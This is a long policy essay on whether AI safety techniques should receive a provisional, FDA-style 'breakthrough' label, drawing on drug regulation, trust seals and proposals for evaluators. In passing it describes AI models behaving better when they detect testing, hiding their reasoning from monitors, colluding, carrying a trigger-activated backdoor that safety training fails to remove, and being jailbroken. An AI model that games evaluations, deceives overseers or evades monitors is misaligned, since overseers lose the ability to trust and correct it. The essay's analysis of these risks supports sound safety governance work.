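The finding comes from models that are long out of date, so the correlations for particular benchmarks may have changed. Some aspects of safety are now getting worse as models improve, as Lindsey's examples of hidden reasoning show. Benchmarks that rise with capability still have the same problem, but no standard correction would work for all benchmarks. Testing the same model with and without the technique avoids most of the difficulty, and a labelling body could reasonably require it.

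### How long should a result stay provisional?

Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety results should remain provisional until they have survived "hostile scrutiny", in which independent teams assume that a result is wrong and try to break it. Ordinary AI research can tolerate a method that fails once in a thousand tries, but in safety research that one failure may be the only thing that matters, and a model may be hiding it.

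AI safety is a long way from meeting this standard. In a pilot study of ten papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. The sample is tiny, and Navaie coded the papers alone. Still, the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing an independent check runs from zero to 28%, which is enough to say that citing one isn't normal practice.

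Navaie asks for different evidence depending on the purpose and claims of the research. Someone exploring an idea need only label speculation and track uncertainties. Researchers whose experiments are meant to guide other research should publish their analysis plan, report failures as well as successes, and release what others need to repeat the work. Claims that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures require independent replication or hostile testing.

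Shah and colleagues give the best argument against waiting for that last step. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which developers have to prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause them. They think very powerful systems could plausibly exist by 2030, so they favour techniques that developers can quickly add to their existing training methods. If a technique works, holding it back while researchers try to break it delays the protection it would provide.

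How much this matters depends on what developers do with an unproven technique. Suppose that early use brings a benefit *b* if the technique works and a cost *c* if it doesn't, and that *p* is the probability that it works. Early use is worthwhile on average when

$$p > \frac{c}{b + c}$$

If a developer adds the technique on top of its existing protections, failure may only waste some computing and cause a few wrongly refused requests. If success would do ten times as much good as failure would do harm, a chance of success of about 9% is enough. If the developer relaxes other protections because it trusts the new technique, failure could do as much harm as success would do good, so the chance has to be above 50%. The first worked example, in which exactly 50% of labelled techniques really work, doesn't meet that threshold.

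The two positions can be reconciled because a provisional label covers the period before hostile testing is complete. Navaie's requirements for experiments that guide research would be a reasonable minimum for granting the label, and hostile replication would be a good confirmatory test. Judging from the pilot study, hardly any technique would qualify if a panel required hostile replication before granting a label. But the panel would have to require it eventually for the label to be provisional in practice.

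Navaie concedes, though, that a laboratory that submits its work to replication by hostile testers will lose time and money to rivals that don't.

### What stronger evidence costs

Researchers have begun to run randomised trials on questions about AI risk. In 2025 the research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to test whether AI could help novices do dangerous work. It randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. For eight weeks the participants attempted basic molecular biology, including the steps needed to rebuild a virus from its genetic sequence.

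Experts had good reason to expect AI to help. One of OpenAI's models had already beaten 94% of virologists on a written test about laboratory problems in their own specialties. But although AI showed signs of helping with individual steps, it made no significant difference to how many people completed all three core tasks. The written test had suggested more danger than the bench work showed, so it is a good example of a surrogate that didn't predict the outcome, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025.

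The trial cost $1.9 million, which is not unusually high for the field. Two leading sets of biology test questions cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Staff were harder to find than money. Four people spent more than a year on the project, which involved designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting volunteers.

Active Site measured a danger, but a similar trial could test a safety technique such as a misuse filter by giving one group a filtered model and another an unfiltered one. The result would be hard to interpret if the unfiltered model barely helped anyone, because the filter would have almost nothing to prevent. Even with a more capable model, the trial might have to be large. Suppose 10% of novices succeeded with the unfiltered model and 5% with the filtered one. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 430 people in each group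 to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two groups together would be more than five times the size of Active Site's whole trial.

They would also have to hurry. While Active Site was running its eight-week trial, AI companies released four new frontier models.

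## Where does the comparison with drugs fail?

Drug researchers don't face the equivalent of four new models in eight weeks, because the human body barely changes during a trial. Some of the other differences between AI and medicine make early evidence for a safety technique harder to trust, while others mean that nobody has to follow it up. Medicine has at least a partial answer to most of these problems.

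### Models change faster than researchers can test them

A drug that works in 2026 will usually still work on the same disease in 2030, but a safety technique that works on one AI model may fail on the next because companies change their models' size, training data and training methods between releases. For example, researchers found in 2026 that models' visible reasoning was becoming less reliable for oversight, so a monitor that reads this reasoning may work less well on newer models.

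Models also change after release. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note in *An FDA for AI?* that other companies can retrain a model or build it into their own software, and that either step can change its risks.

Suppose a technique that works on one generation of models has an 80% chance of working on the next, and a confirmatory test takes three generations to complete. Even if the test shows that the technique worked perfectly on the original model, the chance that it works on the current one is 0.8³, or about 51%.

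Medicine also has targets that change. Flu viruses evolve, so manufacturers update their vaccines every year, and the FDA doesn't require a full new trial each time. AI researchers can also repeat a test much faster than doctors can repeat a trial. If the test is a set of scenarios on a computer, most of the work is writing them, and rerunning them on a new model takes comparatively little effort.

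This is a good reply for techniques with automated tests. But the flu shortcut relies on decades of experience showing which changes to a vaccine matter, and AI researchers have little comparable knowledge about changes to models. Until they have it, a label can mean only that a technique worked on certain named models.

### Models and attackers can react to the test

Unlike a tumour, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result, as it did in the OpenAI and Apollo study. Hostile users can also study a safety technique and look for a way round it.

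Attackers make average results misleading. Suppose a misuse filter blocks 99% of the disguised requests in a test. If each new wording has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 200 wordings has an 87% chance of finding one that works, which they can then share. *Certified Safe* observed in 2024 that researchers were publishing many new jailbreaks every month, some of which still worked on current models. A public label might also help attackers decide which filter is worth attacking.

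Patients react to being studied too, which is why drug trials use placebos and blinding. For AI, the nearest equivalent is "red-teaming", in which testers play the attacker and keep changing their approach. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that regulators run on banks to see what happens in a bad scenario. Withstanding skilled attackers who have plenty of time is much better evidence for a technique than passing a fixed list of questions.

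Like bank stress tests, red teaming can cover only what someone has thought of. The stress tests that financial institutions faced before the 2008 crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Red teams are also better at finding ways to break a filter than at establishing whether a model is behaving well because it has detected them.

### A thousand copies are not a thousand patients

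Patients in a trial have different bodies, so a drug that harms one of them may be fine for the rest. Copies of a model are identical, so a jailbreak that works on one copy of a chatbot will probably work on every other copy with the same settings. This uniformity is also why asking one model more questions is a poor substitute for testing more models, as the previous section showed.

One advantage of identical copies is that an AI company can fix every copy it runs as soon as it finds the fault, whereas a drug company can't do that for people who have already taken a pill. This advantage doesn't extend to models that anyone can download, because the developer no longer controls the copies.

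Developers combine several safety techniques so that one catches what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how much this helps. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they always fail in the same circumstances, the chance is 10%, the same as with one technique.

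Real techniques probably fall in between. Let *s* be the chance of a condition that defeats every technique at once, and let *r* be the chance that any one technique fails when that condition is absent. With *k* techniques, the chance that all of them fail is

$$s + (1-s)\,r^k$$

Suppose each technique fails 10% of the time overall, and half of those failures come from a shared condition. Then *s* is 5% and *r* is about 5.3%. Three such techniques all fail together about 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% if their failures were independent. Adding more techniques barely helps, because the chance that they all fail together can't fall below *s*.

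To see which techniques share weaknesses, Dung and Mai took seven techniques for making models behave well and judged whether each could fail under seven conditions:

- Developers are unwilling to pay for safety.
- AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
- AI systems collude.
- Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave generally.
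- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- Good behaviour in training fails to carry over to new situations.

| Technique | What it does | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Trains a model on people's ratings of its answers | 5 |
| AI feedback | Replaces some or all of those ratings with another AI's | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | Uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model | 6 |
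| Debate | Makes AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Finds and alters a model's internal representation of concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | Has a person split hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Builds a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |

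The first three techniques are the easiest to add to the way companies already train models, and the conditions that threaten them overlap almost completely. All five that threaten human feedback also threaten the other two. Dung and Mai cite an experiment that gives some support to the idea that familiar methods fail together. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) gave a model a hidden flaw that made it misbehave whenever its instructions contained a certain trigger. Human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour, and training against attacks could not reliably remove the flaw, even in combination.

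Other techniques complement each other better. The only weakness that debate and representation engineering clearly share is that good behaviour fails to carry over to new situations. But nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model, and Scientist AI would probably be less capable than ordinary models for years, so companies have little reason to adopt it.

The table records two researchers' judgements about a sample of techniques, and they call their analysis exploratory. They also judge the last two techniques somewhat more harshly in their discussion than the counts suggest. Still, a panel that assessed techniques one by one could easily label three that fail together, and a developer that used all three would look better protected than it was. For drugs that patients take together, the FDA handles this problem by judging the combination, as it did with Temab-A in colorectal cancer.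 A labelling body could do the same, although the number of possible combinations grows quickly as techniques are added.

### The people at risk may not have agreed to it

When a drug goes wrong, it mainly hurts the person who took it. That person can weigh the risks with a doctor, and someone with no other treatment left may reasonably accept weak evidence. If an AI model's filter fails to stop someone from making a weapon, the victims may never have used AI.

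*Certified Safe* describes this as a market failure, because developers and users collect most of the rewards of AI while the largest risks fall on everyone. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) notes that in everyday uses, the "user" of an AI system is often an employer, a bank or a police force, and the person it affects may not know about it or be able to refuse.

This changes the calculation about when to rely on an unproven technique. The earlier threshold, *c*/(*b* + *c*), counted the whole cost of failure. If a developer receives the whole benefit *b* but bears only a fraction *d* of the cost *c*, its own threshold is

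$$p > \frac{dc}{b + dc}$$

If a filter's success would do as much good as its failure would do harm, using it is worthwhile overall only when it has more than a 50% chance of working. A developer that gets all of the benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm would gain on average from using it at any chance above about 9%. Patients bear the harm themselves when they gamble on a breakthrough drug, so we can learn little from their willingness to do so about how much risk a developer should take with a "breakthrough" filter.

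Drugs can also harm people who don't take them. People who take antibiotics carelessly help to breed resistant bacteria that infect others, yet regulators still approve antibiotics. Regulators also consider the public interest, so they could in principle set the threshold at 50% on behalf of everyone affected. But a provisional label leaves the developer to decide how to use the technique.

The worst AI harms may also be too rare for early tests to find. If a failure has a probability *q* on each try, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* independent tries is

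$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

A technique that fails once in 10,000 uses has only about a 10% chance of failing even once in a 1,000-question test. If people then use the model ten million times a day, the technique will fail about 1,000 times daily.

Drug trials miss rare harms for the same reason. A phase 3 trial with 3,000 patients has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, and a lower chance for anything rarer. AI researchers can more easily get a large sample. They would need about 30,000 tries to have the same chance of catching the one-in-10,000 failure, but asking a model 30,000 questions costs far less than enrolling 30,000 patients.

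Numbers help only if testers measure the right things, though, and drug regulators usually know what to measure. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage. It is a common danger with drugs, and doctors have standard measurements and decades of data for it. Carpenter and Ezell argue that nobody can yet assign reliable probabilities to many of AI's possible harms, and that there may be others nobody has imagined. They add that this shouldn't lead regulators to impose the harshest rule whenever someone describes a horrific scenario.

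Drug regulators also learn from reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale. This works tolerably well when each report concerns one patient, but it is a poor way to guard against a failure that could kill thousands of people the first time it happens.

### Nobody has to settle the question

A sponsor with a breakthrough designation still needs FDA approval. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the power to require tests and the power to refuse approval reinforce each other, because a company that can't sell without good results has to run the tests the regulator wants. But the developer of a labelled AI technique could install it and keep advertising the early result. If no law requires a decision, the provisional label may become permanent.

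US law doesn't currently require developers to get approval before releasing an AI model. An executive order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a voluntary scheme for the most capable models. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says that this part does not authorise any compulsory licence or "preclearance". According to the legal commentary site Just Security, the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without authority from an existing statute or a new one.

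The government has nevertheless controlled some releases. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic took them offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, then got the go-ahead for a wider release in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The libertarian Cato Institute, which opposes FDA-style approval for AI, considers this arrangement even worse because companies have no public standard to meet and no proper way to appeal.

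The rules are also hard to examine. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had finalised its framework in August without publishing it. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered.

Even if this counts as licensing, it would not show whether a labelled technique works. The executive order tells officials to measure what a model can do in cyberattacks and defence. A model could pass that review without anyone checking whether the labelled technique had made it safer.

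Other governments have stopped short of FDA-style approval as well:

- California, New York and Illinois have passed laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).
- Britain's business secretary rejected compulsory independent testing in December 2026, arguing that it could cut the country off from technology developed abroad, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports.
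- The European Union comes closer. Its AI Act, as Carpenter and Ezell described it in 2024, requires companies to check high-risk uses of AI against set standards beforehand. That is a check on a finished system, though, so it need not settle whether any one technique works.

Some countries, perhaps including China, may have stricter rules. US law could also change, since a Senate draft bill would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

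A defender of the label could reply that legal power doesn't guarantee follow-up studies in medicine either. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. A label with a fixed expiry date might do better, even without legal force.

The FDA also started out weak. From 1906 the federal government could inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but it couldn't stop most of them from reaching the market. Congress required evidence of safety in 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and evidence of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulation could develop in a similar way, with regulators learning what to measure from lighter schemes. They also acknowledge that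 with the worst AI risks, there may be no chance to learn from the first disaster.

### What exactly would the label cover?

A drug is a particular molecule, so the FDA can pool data from thousands of patients who all took the same thing. AI products have no natural boundary between one product and the next. Carpenter and Ezell ask when a modified model becomes a new one, and whether what testers learn about one version applies to another. Without answers, a regulator can't say which products need approval or combine evidence from different versions.

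It is just as hard to say which companies and models the rules should cover. The AI Now Institute points out that if every company that builds AI for its own use belongs to the AI industry, then Walmart does too. The US government apparently plans to leave cheaper open models out of its voluntary reviews (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*), but a cheap model can still be dangerous if it is capable enough.

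*Certified Safe* would require approval only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. This threshold is easy to measure and keeps the number of reviews manageable. But AI Now Institute objects that risk depends heavily on how people use a model. The threshold can also go out of date quickly, as an example in *Certified Safe* itself shows. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and by late 2023 a model with 7 billion scored higher on a standard test.

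#### Three views of approval for AI

Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving AI models may not exist yet. They think the two most serious obstacles are that regulators would struggle to enforce tests and restrictions, and that AI lacks the large samples and well-defined risks that drug regulators rely on. They don't think either is necessarily permanent.

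The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, is more encouraged by the FDA's history. It credits the agency with helping to turn a drug industry full of quack remedies into one that people trust, largely by forcing companies to find out how their products work. It argues that AI companies similarly have little reason to produce or share such information unless someone makes them. It wants regulators to ask whether AI products deliver their promised benefits, as well as whether they do harm.

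The institute objects to the fees that drug companies pay towards the FDA's reviews, which could give the companies influence over the agency. It does not say whether AI needs a regulator of its own. It thinks the FDA's methods suit specific applications better than general-purpose models, because testers can't list in advance everything that could go wrong with a model that people use for almost anything. A tool for screening job applicants, by contrast, has a stated purpose that a regulator can test it against.

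*Certified Safe* presents the most optimistic view of approving the models themselves, and it borrows mainly from aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new aircraft design by agreeing on a list of safety requirements with the manufacturer and then checking tests of each one. Under the proposal, a developer would need permission before training a very large model, partly because someone could steal it before its release. During training, the regulator would set the requirements and the developer would plan experiments to meet them. The developer would then run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results before allowing release.

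Aviation is a better match than medicine in one respect. Engineers can learn a great deal from a few prototypes, just as AI researchers have to learn from a few models. But engineers can do this because they understand the physics of flight and know most of the ways an aircraft can fail. *Certified Safe* admits that nobody has a comparable list of the ways AI can fail, or reliable experiments for every failure that would be on it.

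The proposal also cites aviation's safety record, with only two deaths in US commercial flights between 2010 and 2024. That count excludes crashes abroad. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a type the FAA had certified, crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people.

#### Which objections apply to a label?

All three works are about approval, and some of the objections to approval matter much less for a voluntary label.

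| Problem | Compulsory approval | Provisional label |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the product | Serious, because companies must know when the law applies | Smaller, because the label can name one version of a technique and the models tested |
| Developers who avoid review | Serious, because the regulator has to find them | Minor, because using an unlabelled technique is legal |
| Countries with weaker rules | Serious, because dangerous work can move there | Minor, because the label forbids nothing |
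| Models that behave well only in tests | Serious | Equally serious |
| Harms nobody has imagined | Serious, because the regulator may let a dangerous model through | Serious if people read the label as a general promise of safety |
| Early results that nobody follows up | Smaller, because the regulator can refuse permission | Serious, because nothing forces a decision |

A label is easier to run mainly because it doesn't include the power to stop a release, which avoids most of the enforcement problem. The AI Now Institute considers that power potentially the strongest a regulator can have.

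A body that labelled AI safety techniques would also lack the help that the FDA gets from doctors and insurers. Doctors can decline to prescribe a drug they don't trust, and insurers can refuse to pay for it. The AI Now Institute calls them an important second line of defence when the regulator has not been strict enough. Few people in AI have a comparable duty to the person at risk, so a company's claim about a labelled technique could reach the public without anyone questioning it first.

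## How would developers respond, and who could award the label?

The more a claim is worth to a company, the harder the company would push it if nobody questioned it. Share prices give a rough measure of what a breakthrough designation is worth to a drug company, because investors react within days of the announcement. There is no equivalent data for AI, but the drug studies suggest which developers would want a label most.

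### What is the designation worth to a company?

Re (2016), in *Stock Market Reaction to FDA Breakthrough Therapy Designation*, examined 74 announcements from 2013 to 2015. Re used 90 days of earlier trading to estimate how each company's shares usually moved with the stock market, then calculated the "abnormal return" on the day of the announcement:

$$AR = R - (\alpha + \beta R_m)$$

Here *R* is the return on the company's shares, *R*ₘ is the return on the market, and *α* and *β* describe the usual relationship between them. The average abnormal return was 1.3%, just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Much of it came from one small company, Catalyst, whose abnormal return was 43%. Without Catalyst, the average would be about 0.7%.

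Smaller companies gained much more. Re's fitted line implies a gain of about 10% over three days for a company worth $100 million, and almost nothing for one worth $100 billion.

A later study covered 143 designations and left out any that coincided with other big news, such as trial results. According to MedCity News' *FDA might call a drug a ‘breakthrough’* (2019), shares of companies with no product on the market rose by an average of 9% at their peak and then declined. Shares of companies that already sold drugs did not change.

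Some published figures are higher. Williamson, Hasan and Gc (2025), in *Economic and developmental impacts of FDA designations*, pooled 25 studies and found an average first-day gain of 5.9%, but that figure combines several FDA designations. Fast track had the largest effect, though investors may get used to a label. Michaeli and colleagues note that fast track's effect on share prices seems to have shrunk over the years.

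Designated drugs also sell better, with median peak sales of $544 million, compared with $426 million for other drugs, according to *Quantifying Market Trajectories*. The designation may have little to do with the gap, though, because good drugs would sell well without it.

For a large drug company, the main benefit is probably the FDA's help, which shortens late-stage development by about a quarter. A small company's share price also rises briefly, which is useful if the company is about to raise money.

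Because AI techniques have no approval process to speed up, a label would have to offer developers other benefits. At a panel in February 2026, Shana Mansbach of the think tank Fathom, which wants private organisations to verify AI systems, listed three: clearer legal liability, access to insurance, and an advantage with buyers such as school superintendents. Hiroki Hibuka, a Japanese specialist in AI policy, doubted that executives would pay for audits without a clear economic benefit. He suggested that governments could create one by buying only verified products, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026).

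If AI follows the pattern in drugs, a label would matter most to a start-up that sells a misuse filter and much less to the few companies that build the most capable models. Those companies might still want one to show regulators that they take safety seriously and don't need stricter rules.

### Companies announce grants more readily than losses

By the end of 2015 the FDA had granted 118 designations, and Re found that sponsors had publicised all but about ten.

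Lost designations seem to get less publicity. The FDA's drug centre rescinded 18 designations up to September 2019. In *Competition and Executive Compensation*, Garfinkel, Hammoudeh and colleagues (2023) used public sources to list designations from roughly the same period. They dropped five that the FDA had rescinded, which left 253. Some of the other 13 rescinded designations may have fallen outside their sample for unrelated reasons, so this is only a hint that companies kept losses quiet.

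Companies can't always do that. Pink Sheet's *As “Breakthrough Therapy” Designations Rise, So Do Disclosure Questions* points out that even a refusal may be a "material event" for a small company, meaning one important enough to investors that the company may have to disclose it. That may be why Trevena and Tonix announced in 2019 that they had lost the designation. But a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could lose the label on one safety technique without its investors caring, and a private start-up has no public shareholders to inform, so the awarding body would have to announce losses of the label itself.

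### Would the weakest techniques apply first?

A voluntary seal may attract the applicants who least deserve it, a problem economists call adverse selection. A trust badge helps a dubious website much more than one that everybody already trusts, so if the badge is easy to get, the sites that carry it can end up less trustworthy than average.

Benjamin Edelman of Harvard Business School tested the idea on TRUSTe, then the best-known privacy seal for websites. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, he checked more than 500,000 popular sites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that flagged dangerous sites. Of the sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. An untrustworthy site was therefore a little over twice as likely as a trustworthy one to have the seal.

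Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which is a reason for some caution. But *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* reports that the difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites. BBBOnline, a rival seal with stricter requirements, did not show the same problem. Edelman reported the result again in a 2011 journal article, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*.

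TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Both sides could be right, since TRUSTe may have improved every site it certified and still have attracted worse sites than average. It also had a reason to be lenient, because its income came from the companies it certified, as eWEEK noted.

In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, charged that TRUSTe had skipped promised annual rechecks in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. So for years, many websites displayed seals based on out-of-date checks. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

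Adverse selection would make an AI label less reliable even if the tests stayed the same. In the earlier example, 20% of all techniques and half of the labelled ones worked. If developers are twice as likely to apply with a technique that doesn't work as with one that does, only 11% of applicants will have a working technique, and the share of labelled techniques that work will fall from a half to a third.

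The problem may be milder for safety techniques than for websites, because researchers often don't know whether a new technique works, whereas dishonest website owners know that their sites are dishonest. The main danger is developers who have seen disappointing internal results and apply with only the good ones. Drugs designated by the FDA appear to be somewhat better than average, which is also encouraging, but the FDA turns down most requests, whereas TRUSTe accepted nearly nine in ten.

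### A safer technique can lead to a riskier release

A developer with a labelled technique may feel able to release a more capable model, or to let a model do more without supervision. Total risk can then rise even if the technique works.

Suppose a technique prevents a fraction *e* of failures, and the developer responds by multiplying the model's exposure by *m*. Exposure here means the number of times people use the model multiplied by the harm that each failure would do. The expected harm changes by a factor of

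$$m(1-e)$$

so it rises whenever *m* is greater than 1/(1 − *e*). A technique that prevents 97% of failures, which is roughly what OpenAI and Apollo Research measured for covert actions, leaves a lot of room. The developer could increase exposure about 33 times before it was back where it started.

But early results tend to be exaggerated. Say the developer relies on the 97% figure and increases exposure tenfold, expecting total harm to fall by 70%. If the technique prevents only half of failures in real use, total harm will be five times what it was.

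More use also brings more benefits, so accepting a higher total risk isn't always a mistake. But the developer should make that decision openly, and a label on one part of the system is little help in judging how much more exposure is acceptable. Drug sponsors are less tempted to expand use because of a label, since they still need approval.

### Would recognition draw more effort into safety?

The best argument for accepting these risks is that safety research needs more money and attention, and a respected label could attract both. Some evidence suggests that the FDA's designation changes what other companies work on. Garfinkel and colleagues studied companies developing drugs for the same disease as a newly designated drug. Those whose shares fell furthest after the announcement became more likely to start new drug projects, including some that used technologies they had never tried.

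This may be a change of direction rather than extra investment. Garfinkel and colleagues found no significant effect on research spending across all rivals, and two of them had found in earlier work that designations tend to discourage rivals from continuing in the same disease area.

A similar response in AI could be useful. If a label for one kind of misuse filter led other researchers to try different methods, developers would have more techniques that don't all fail together. But if those researchers stopped working on misuse, users would depend on a single technique supported only by early evidence.

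Developers also have some reason to improve their safeguards without a label. Stephen Clare, who co-led the writing of the International AI Safety Report, told the panel that covered Fathom's proposal that at the start of 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute could find a "universal jailbreak" for a new model within minutes. A year later, it took seven to ten hours for the latest models, according to Digital Watch. A label would probably add more incentive where customers can't see the benefit, as with techniques that stop a model from deceiving its own developer.

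### Who could award it?

The awarding body would need versions of a model with and without the technique to compare them, and for the most advanced models only the developer can supply both. Testing only the finished product would also miss some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst arise while a company is using a model internally, before release, and that many depend on the company's own procedures.

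There are four plausible kinds of body, and each is weak somewhere.

| Body | Access to models | Expertise | Independence | Power to revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Mostly voluntary in the US | Strong on weapons, weaker on the newest AI methods | Good, if developers don't write its tests and politicians leave it alone | Strong, if it owns the label |
| Licensed private verifier | Depends on the law or the contract | Mostly still to be built | Weak if developers choose and pay it | Good, if the government can also cancel its licence |
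| Independent evaluator | The best so far, on the developer's terms | Strong, but few staff | Mixed | Can withdraw a label, but may lose access |
| Industry body | Good, if members cooperate | Strong | Weak | Weak, because members would be judging each other |

#### A government institute

The obvious US candidate to award the label is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests some models before release by agreement with their developers. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would make these tests compulsory. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, read the blueprint clause by clause and found that CAISI still couldn't block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

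That is a serious weakness in an approval system but a small one for a label, because CAISI could refuse a label without blocking anything. It would only need to ensure that a missed deadline never counted as a pass.

Khan's other criticisms also apply to a label. The government has classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers, but it lacks the developers' staff and their latest methods. The blueprint would have CAISI develop its tests jointly with the companies it measures, which would give them a chance to influence the results. There is also no agreed way to measure some of the dangers, such as loss of control over an AI system.

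None of the June proposals gave CAISI the job of judging individual safety techniques, as far as Khan's analysis shows. Their legal force also varies. The president's executive order took effect, but its review scheme is voluntary. The Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, was a discussion draft. Anthropic's proposal, made eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests. Neither company's proposal has any force unless lawmakers adopt it.

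The more concrete changes since then have been voluntary. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

#### A licensed private verifier

Under Fathom's plan, the government would set goals for AI products, such as protecting children or personal data, and license private organisations to check whether products meet them. The developer of a product that passed would get a "rebuttable presumption" in court, meaning judges would assume the developer had taken proper care unless the person suing proved otherwise.

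Mansbach expects verifiers to compete by developing better tests. They might also compete by making their tests easier to pass, as TRUSTe's business model suggests, especially if each developer can pick its own verifier. The government would have to check the verifiers' work and cancel the licences of lenient ones. Khan questions whether the US needs a new private industry, since there are about five leading laboratories and government testing could be faster and more independent.

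The legal protection would also be a poor match for a provisional label. A person harmed by an AI system shouldn't have a harder time in court because one of its safety techniques did well in early tests.

#### An independent evaluator

Outside evaluators gained much better access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic gave six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, workspace, company equipment and access to its internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

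The first results show how much that exception can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR used its right to tell readers about the removal. Redactions had been much less of a problem in METR's earlier exercise with four companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

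A label could work even if some of the evidence behind it stayed confidential, because the FDA keeps sponsors' data confidential when it grants a designation. But the public has more reason to trust a regulator with legal duties than an outside evaluator whose access depends on the company.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo gets six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access limited to agreed areas, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests of how its models behave, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

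OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to run it and the evaluators are credible.

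In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it has granted. The last point is the strongest. If Anthropic withdrew METR's access, METR could embarrass the company by objecting publicly, but it couldn't make Anthropic restore access.

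Evaluators also have conflicts of interest over particular techniques. Apollo helped OpenAI test the training against covert actions, so it shouldn't decide whether that training deserves a label. Goodfire has sold tools for reading models' internal workings, so it shouldn't judge competing tools. Such conflicts would be common because the field is small.

#### An industry body

Developers could set up a labelling body themselves. They have the models, experts and money, so it could start quickly. But its members would decide whether to give a competitor an advantage or take one away, and they would all benefit if the public thought AI was safer than it is.

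An industry body run by insurers would have better incentives, because insurers lose money when a product they trusted fails. Insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-safety organisation that Mansbach cites as a model. But she says insurers are currently refusing to cover products that use AI, so they may not yet be willing to pay for the testing.

In the most convincing arrangement, a government institute would own the label and decide when to grant or revoke it, while independent evaluators with no stake in the technique would run the tests. This would combine the institute's authority with the evaluators' expertise, since neither has both. Both would still need access that developers can't withdraw when the results are bad, which only a law or a binding contract can guarantee.

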